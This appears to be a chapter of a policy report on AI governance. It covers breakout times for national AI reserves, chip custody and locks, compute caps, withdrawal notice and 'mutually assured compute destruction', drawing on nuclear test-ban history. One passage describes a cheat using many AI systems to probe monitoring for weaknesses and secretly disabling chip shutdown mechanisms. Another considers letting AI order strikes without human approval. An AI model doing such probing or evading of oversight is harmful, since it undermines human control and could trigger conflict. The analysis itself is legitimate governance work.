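A reserve's breakout time, meaning how long its owner would need to build general AI from it, has to be short enough to protect the owner but long enough not to frighten everyone else.

### Fast enough for the owner, slow enough for rivals

Suppose that every side is holding back and a rival secretly starts to build general AI. The owner of a reserve has to notice, decide what to do, and build its own general AI before the rival gains a decisive lead:

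time to notice + time to decide + breakout time < rival's time to a decisive lead

If noticing takes one month, deciding takes another, and the rival needs 12 months for a decisive lead, the owner's breakout time has to be under 10 months.

Now suppose that the owner is the one that breaks out. Its rivals are safe only if they can detect the breakout and answer it before the owner finishes:

breakout time > time to detect + time to answer

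If detection takes two months and a response takes three, breakout time must be longer than five months. A reserve that takes eight months to use is therefore acceptable to all parties. American officials assessing the START treaty in 1989 thought about cheating in a similar way. Gan notes that they distinguished between collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and taking countermeasures in time.

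A rival usually can't respond in time by restarting its own work on general AI. If it also needs eight months, it can't finish in three, so sanctions, sabotage, or talks backed by a threat to restart have to work within those three months. If restarting is its only option, the rival will finish late and will be safe only if a lag of a few months is not decisive.

Realistic reserves tend to fall outside the range of five to 10 months. An actor with a stored frontier model could have it running within days, much too fast for its rivals. An actor with plenty of chips but no stored model might need one to two years, which is too slow for its own purposes. A reserve made up of chips, a practised team and a rather old model might come closer to the range.

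Sometimes no breakout time works. In the example, the four delays (noticing, deciding, detecting and answering) add up to seven months, so a breakout time can work only if a decisive lead takes longer than that to gain. If gaining the lead took only six months, breakout time would have to be both under four months and over five, which is impossible.

Growing compute makes this worse, because it shortens breakout times even if everybody complies. If a breakout takes a fixed amount of research and research speed grows at a rate γ, one that would have taken B₀ months at the start of the restraint will, after d months, take

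B = ln[1 + (e^(γB₀) − 1) × e^(−γd)]/γ

Gan applies this formula to two equally capable rivals, assuming that compute doubles every six months and research speed doubles every year. An eight-month breakout time then falls below five months after 9.7 months of restraint. The 12 months the rival needs to gain a decisive lead shrink in the same way. The table is based on the assumption that governments do not get faster at noticing, deciding and responding in the meantime.

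| Months of restraint | Breakout time of the reserve | Must be under (for the owner) | Must be over (for rivals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 5 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 5 |
| 12 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 18 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 24 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 5 |

Soon after the first year, no breakout time suits both sides. By month 18, the breakout time is too short for rivals and slightly too long for the reserve's owner. In practice, breakout time would probably fall more slowly, because the formula treats the whole breakout as research that more chips speed up, but some of it is hiring and construction.

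### Staying ready without using the reserve

After a 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, the United States tried to stay ready to resume them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had set out safeguards, and Congress tied its approval of the treaty to them. In his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963), President Kennedy promised to continue underground tests, stay ready to resume the banned ones, improve the detection of violations and maintain strong weapons laboratories. In a separate message to the Senate, he presented readiness to resume testing as further protection against secret Soviet tests.

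Readiness mattered so much because the United States had been slow to resume testing after the earlier moratorium. According to the foreword to William Ogle's book on that episode, the country had dismantled most of its test infrastructure in Nevada and the Pacific after 1958.

American readiness to resume testing lasted for a while and then declined. A 1968 plan listed tests that would take place between two months and two years after an order to resume. In October 1969 the government cut the funding and accepted a slower response. It put its facilities on Johnston Atoll, in the Pacific, on minimum maintenance and planned to reoccupy them if tests resumed. The Joint Chiefs still judged readiness adequate in a report on 1975 and 1976. The cuts lengthened American breakout time while the treaty held, whereas growing compute would shorten it in AI.

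Kennedy had earlier said it was impossible to keep top scientists ready during a complete halt to nuclear testing. The 1963 treaty largely avoided this problem because it still allowed underground tests, which gave the laboratories real experiments to do. A comparable rule for AI might let a small team train modest general models in a monitored data centre. This would keep the team in practice, but the actor would no longer be using only narrow AI.

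Readiness helps the owner. In Gan's main example, a one-month delay in restarting ends cooperation about four months sooner. But readiness is also a risk to rivals, because an owner that can restart quickly can also break out quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union could tolerate this risk because both had large nuclear arsenals and neither would be helpless if the other tested first.

An actor holding an AI reserve could instead concentrate on noticing and deciding faster. Better intelligence about rivals, or a law that sets out in advance who decides on a restart, would help it respond faster without speeding up its own breakout. Better detection is probably the most useful of Kennedy's promises to copy.

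### Joint custody of models and chips

Joint custody is meant to let the owner of a reserve use it to answer a breach but not to commit one. No one seems to have proposed this in detail for AI. For a stored model, the simplest version is to encrypt the file and split the key between the owner and a rival, so that neither can run the model alone. The rival then has little to fear from the model. But if the rival breaks out, it will withhold its half of the key, and the owner will be unable to run the model when it needs it.

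A neutral keyholder could release the key after a proven breach by the other side. The owner could then use the reserve quickly in defence but only slowly in attack, as both sides want. However, the keyholder would need time to judge the evidence, which would add to the owner's delay. A powerful rival could also threaten the keyholder. Aarne and Petrie see a similar difficulty with chips that would not run a new model until its owner had shared it with other countries. They think such a rule would be hard to enforce without a trusted third party.

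A more basic problem is that the owner cannot prove it has no second copy of the model. Chips suit joint custody better because nobody can copy them. The owner could move its surplus chips from its data centres to a warehouse with seals and cameras that both sides monitor. The owner could still break the seals, since the warehouse would be on its own territory, but its rivals would know within a day or so.

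Using these chips would then take roughly seven to 10 months, which falls within the range in the example. Epoch AI allows about 150 days to fit out a finished building. A million chips would need another 67 to 158 days to run the experiments and training behind a model like Grok 4. Detection would also take days instead of two months, so rivals could accept a breakout time of little more than three months.

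Keeping the chips in a warehouse looks like one of the better compromises, at least for an actor that has no stored frontier model. However, the chips earn nothing and become outdated while they are stored, and the arrangement covers only the chips that the owner has declared.

### Chips that stop without a rival's permission

Another way to control chips is to design them to stop working unless they regularly receive a code from the rival country. Aarne and Petrie describe a version in which each bloc of states can disable much of the others' AI compute by withholding operating licences. They compare this to the threat of sabotaging a rival's AI project, but with less physical destruction. Governments could also refuse licences for chips reported missing, which would make it harder to divert them to a secret project.

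This appeals to rivals because they could respond to a breakout in hours instead of three months. They would still have to detect the breakout, but being able to respond that quickly could let them accept a much faster reserve.

A rival could also turn off the owner's chips. A cheat might secretly learn to remove the locks from its own chips, begin its breakout, and then stop sending codes to everyone else. Aarne and Petrie see a related danger in chips that enforce common rules which no state can change alone. The cheat would have had years to find a way around the rules, while its victims would have to start looking after the breach. If an agreement relies only on verification, the victims can drop their own restraint the same day, so Aarne and Petrie think such agreements would probably be more stable.

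A simple model of two rivals shows why it matters if the victim of a broken agreement is slow to respond. Suppose winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power, and losing it is worth nothing. The side that breaks the agreement first has a 75 per cent chance of winning, and the race carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe is no worse than losing, breaking the agreement is worth about 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.01, compared with 1 for keeping it. If a catastrophe is even somewhat worse, keeping the agreement is the better choice. But if locks on the reserve delayed the victim enough to raise the cheat's chance of winning to 90 per cent, cheating would be worth 1.22 on the same assumption, and only a much worse catastrophe would deter it.

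The argument reverses if someone could gain a decisive lead within hours of breaking the rules, because no victim could respond in time anyway. Aarne and Petrie do not find this plausible now, but it would become more plausible after a decade of growing compute.

Governments would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the locks. If inspectors took apart one finished chip in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of sampling at least one from a batch of 1,000 altered chips, and would almost certainly sample one from a batch of 10,000. A large training run needs more than 10,000 chips, so these inspections should catch tampering on that scale. But Aarne and Petrie point out that stealing a finished model might require only one compromised chip. Locks are therefore better at preventing large training runs than at controlling a model that already exists.

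### Caps on new compute

Growing compute shortens breakout time, so governments could limit that growth. Aarne and Petrie think governments could enforce a cap on total data-centre compute by tracking the chip supply, without special hardware. In the example, breakout time would take about 18 months to fall from eight months to five if compute doubled every year, compared with just under 10 months if it doubled every six months. If compute stopped growing, only better methods would shorten breakout time.

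Better methods could shorten a breakout even without new chips, though. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If such improvements speed up a breakout as much as extra chips do, they would cut the time it takes from eight months to five in about a year. A cap on compute therefore works much better if research on general AI also slows down. Narrow-only restraint should slow that research somewhat, since it removes the main reason to do it.

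A cap would also preserve the existing distribution of chips. The leading country would probably like that, but a country with a tenth as many chips might refuse to sign unless it could catch up first.

### Notice before withdrawal

Many treaties let a country leave if it gives notice. Finke recommends four months' notice for an agreement that limits the size of AI training runs. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips for a run at the limit and has just started to build a data centre for them. The fastest build so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the data centre opened.

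Finke assumes that members cannot predict or prevent such a project and that construction does not get faster. Four months is a fairly short notice period for a treaty. Of 86 international agreements in a study he cites, only about 28 per cent had shorter ones.

A notice period can make a fast reserve acceptable to rivals. If the owner has a three-month breakout time and must give four months' notice before starting, rivals get seven months of warning. But if the owner must also give notice before responding to a rival's breach, an eight-month reserve becomes too slow. Noticing the breach, deciding to respond, waiting out the notice period and building the system would take 14 months, two more than the rival needs for a decisive lead. The agreement should therefore waive the notice period after a proven breach.

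The withdrawal clause also has to forbid preparation during the notice period. Otherwise the departing country could spend four months linking chips and running experiments, then start its main training run on the first legal day. Finke raises the same concern about agreements with a fixed end date, because developers who expect no renewal would use the last months to prepare.

Requiring notice helps only when a country withdraws openly, since a country that breaks the agreement in secret won't announce it. Governments may also disagree about whether a withdrawal is valid. North Korea said it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but according to Finke, the United Nations does not recognise its withdrawal as legitimate.

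### Matched safety research

Countries could also give each other more reason to keep an agreement. Gan considers a rule that requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, with inspectors checking that it does. In his simulation, the rule lowers the chance of catastrophe over a 36-month pause from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent.

Gan then applies the same proportional cut to his game between two countries, where the assumed risk under cooperation falls from 10 to 6.8 per cent. Pausing becomes worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, so cheating is less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring. Cooperation requires a response window of 5.4 months instead of 6.9, and in the example it lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

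Matched safety research does not change breakout time. A reserve that could be put to use too quickly for rivals still can be, but they have less reason to expect that it will be. If both sides were limited to using narrow AI, they would also have to let safety researchers run old general models, perhaps in a shared laboratory.

### Destroying what was built during the agreement

Plan A slows the development of general AI but lets compute keep growing, so it needs a way to undo that growth if the agreement fails. Its solution is called mutually assured compute destruction. Each side would put its new data centres where the other side can destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The new chips would also stop working without codes from the other side.

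Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, explains the reasoning in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Destroying the new data centres would return a renewed race to roughly the speed it would have had before the agreement. Kokotajlo prefers foreign sites because Chinese missiles fired at data centres near Washington could start a world war. If Chinese troops moved to seize American data centres in Mongolia, the staff would presumably destroy the chips before the troops arrived.

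Each country would also keep some chips in "cold storage", where the other could not destroy them. These stocks would match what countries had before the agreement, so the United States would hold ten times as much as China. Because this reserve would be fixed in size, breakout time would not fall as the world built more chips, provided everything else really was destroyed. It would still fall as methods improved.

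Tom Davidson, in an essay for Forethought, objects that detection may be too slow. If an intelligence explosion takes only a week or two, a delay of several days could let the cheat finish, or at least copy its new models and methods to a safe place before the data centres are destroyed. The cheat might also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson suggests that developers everywhere should train their systems to refuse such work.

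His second objection is that destruction may be too slow. A country planning to cheat could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism and have troops ready to fly in and defend its data centres. Keeping each country's forces away from its own data centres would help. But the scheme gets harder with a third power. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States would then need China's help to stop a European breakout.

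Davidson's third and greatest worry is that a country may not be willing to carry out its threat to destroy a cheat's data centres. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. Here the same fear would discourage a country from punishing the cheat, because it would lose its own data centres in return. Suppose the United States cheats. China can destroy American data centres and lose nearly all its own AI compute, or it can join the race. Destroying them would even weaken China's position, because its compute would fall from over half of America's to a tenth. To stop the cheat from quickly rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

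Davidson suggests making the threat believable by letting AI systems order the strikes without human approval. This would remove human hesitation, but a false alarm could ruin two economies, so it seems a poor trade unless monitoring is extremely reliable.

One critic of the AI Futures Project's plan doubts that governments would sign up, partly because it has no procedure for settling disputes about what is safe, apart from leaders bargaining and threatening each other. A country that depended less on AI chips might also trigger the destruction just to hurt its rival. The critic adds that experts would probably disagree about whether an intelligence explosion had begun, whereas nuclear powers can watch for missile launches on radar. One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be much better than the present situation, and invited proposals for a better procedure.

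The threat of mutual destruction of data centres might work better if countries used only narrow AI. A country whose economy did not run on general AI would lose much less if its own data centres were destroyed in return for destroying a rival's, so its threat would be easier to believe. There would also be fewer new chips to destroy.

To avoid the build-up, Davidson leans towards banning new chip factories and data centres first, and letting AI improve slowly through better software. If the agreement broke down, there would then be far less compute for a race. The main drawback is that developers would lose the extra compute that makes safer designs practical. Software improvements could also leak to secret projects. Still, Davidson argues that governments should begin with the choice that is easier to reverse, because they could allow more chips later but would find it very hard to scrap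 valuable data centres.

### Keeping almost no reserve

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, published the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues in November 2025. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. It would also forbid research that would make general AI more capable, with exceptions for safe, specific applications such as self-driving cars.

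These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted maximum. Even Evo 2, the DNA model, took about twice the maximum, so a narrow-only actor might find the limit too low for its largest scientific models.

Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities. They want to restrict research because better methods would otherwise make any fixed limit less effective each year, until home computers were enough to train a dangerous system. Progress can also come suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to two years of typical progress.

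Under this agreement, nobody would train new frontier models, and teams would lose practice. But the chips would remain, and people could go on using existing general models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this might leave breakout time too short. They add that if an existing model could do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to control how people ran it. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. As a compromise, the draft agreement keeps both and relies on monitoring and enforcement to stop a breakout.

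The timing conditions favour scrapping the chips if everyone does it. Suppose a rival would then need 120 months to gain a decisive lead. With the same delays as before, any breakout time between five and 118 months would suit both sides. Governments could be slow to notice and decide, and still have years to spare.

The danger is that somebody keeps a hidden stock of chips. Someone who hid 100,000 chips would be a minor competitor in a world with hundreds of millions of them, but if everyone else had scrapped theirs, they would be far ahead and could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in less than six months. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to search for existing chips instead of relying on owners to declare them. They argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if that is a small share of the total.

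A party that had kept no reserve could not respond to such cheating by restarting. It would have to depend on sanctions, sabotage or military force, which might not work against a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might one day have to choose between trusting the agreement to stop a covert project and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves. An honest party that had scrapped its chips would no longer have that choice. Scher and colleagues also expect that, even if no one cheated, their milder draft would mean forgoing useful AI, exposing sensitive information, and giving up the United States' technological lead.

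Keeping almost no reserve is safest when governments are confident they have found nearly all the chips. If they are not confident, each has good reason to keep some reserve, and sealed chips would alarm rivals less than a stored frontier model.

### What one actor can do alone

An actor could take several of these measures without an agreement. The United States attached the safeguards of 1963 to its own approval of the test ban without asking for Soviet consent. An actor could improve its intelligence about rivals and settle in advance how it would decide on a restart. It could stop buying chips, put its surplus chips in a sealed warehouse, and invite a neutral body to monitor the seals. It could also pass a law that requires four months' public notice before any return to general AI. A later government could repeal the law, but doing so would warn others.

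Rival-controlled codes and mutual destruction make sense only if both sides accept them. An actor that gave its rival control over its chips and got nothing in return would lose its insurance, while the rival's reserve would remain as dangerous as before. Matched safety research also needs a partner, but an actor can publish its own safety research in the hope that others will use it.

The right choice depends on what rivals are doing. If they are also holding back, sealed chips and a promise of notice could reassure them with fairly little sacrifice by the owner. If they are already building general AI, they have little to fear from a reserve, and measures that delay its use mainly hurt the owner. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An actor in that position needs speed and good intelligence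 more than it needs to reassure rivals.

Kokotajlo suggests a milder step that the United States could take alone, which is to require AI companies to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research and training. He thinks research and training now take perhaps half. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he guesses that the requirement would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. He expects China to gain only a little ground, because its developers copy so much from American ones. The requirement would be fairly easy to enforce, but companies would go on building general AI under it, so it would restrain them much less than a limit to narrow systems would.

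Governments can also locate the chips in their own countries. Kokotajlo points out that if smuggled chips are scattered around China without Beijing's knowledge, Beijing could not prove it was complying with an agreement even if it wanted to. Without a register of chips, a government would have trouble showing a rival how large its reserve was, though the register itself would not limit the reserve.
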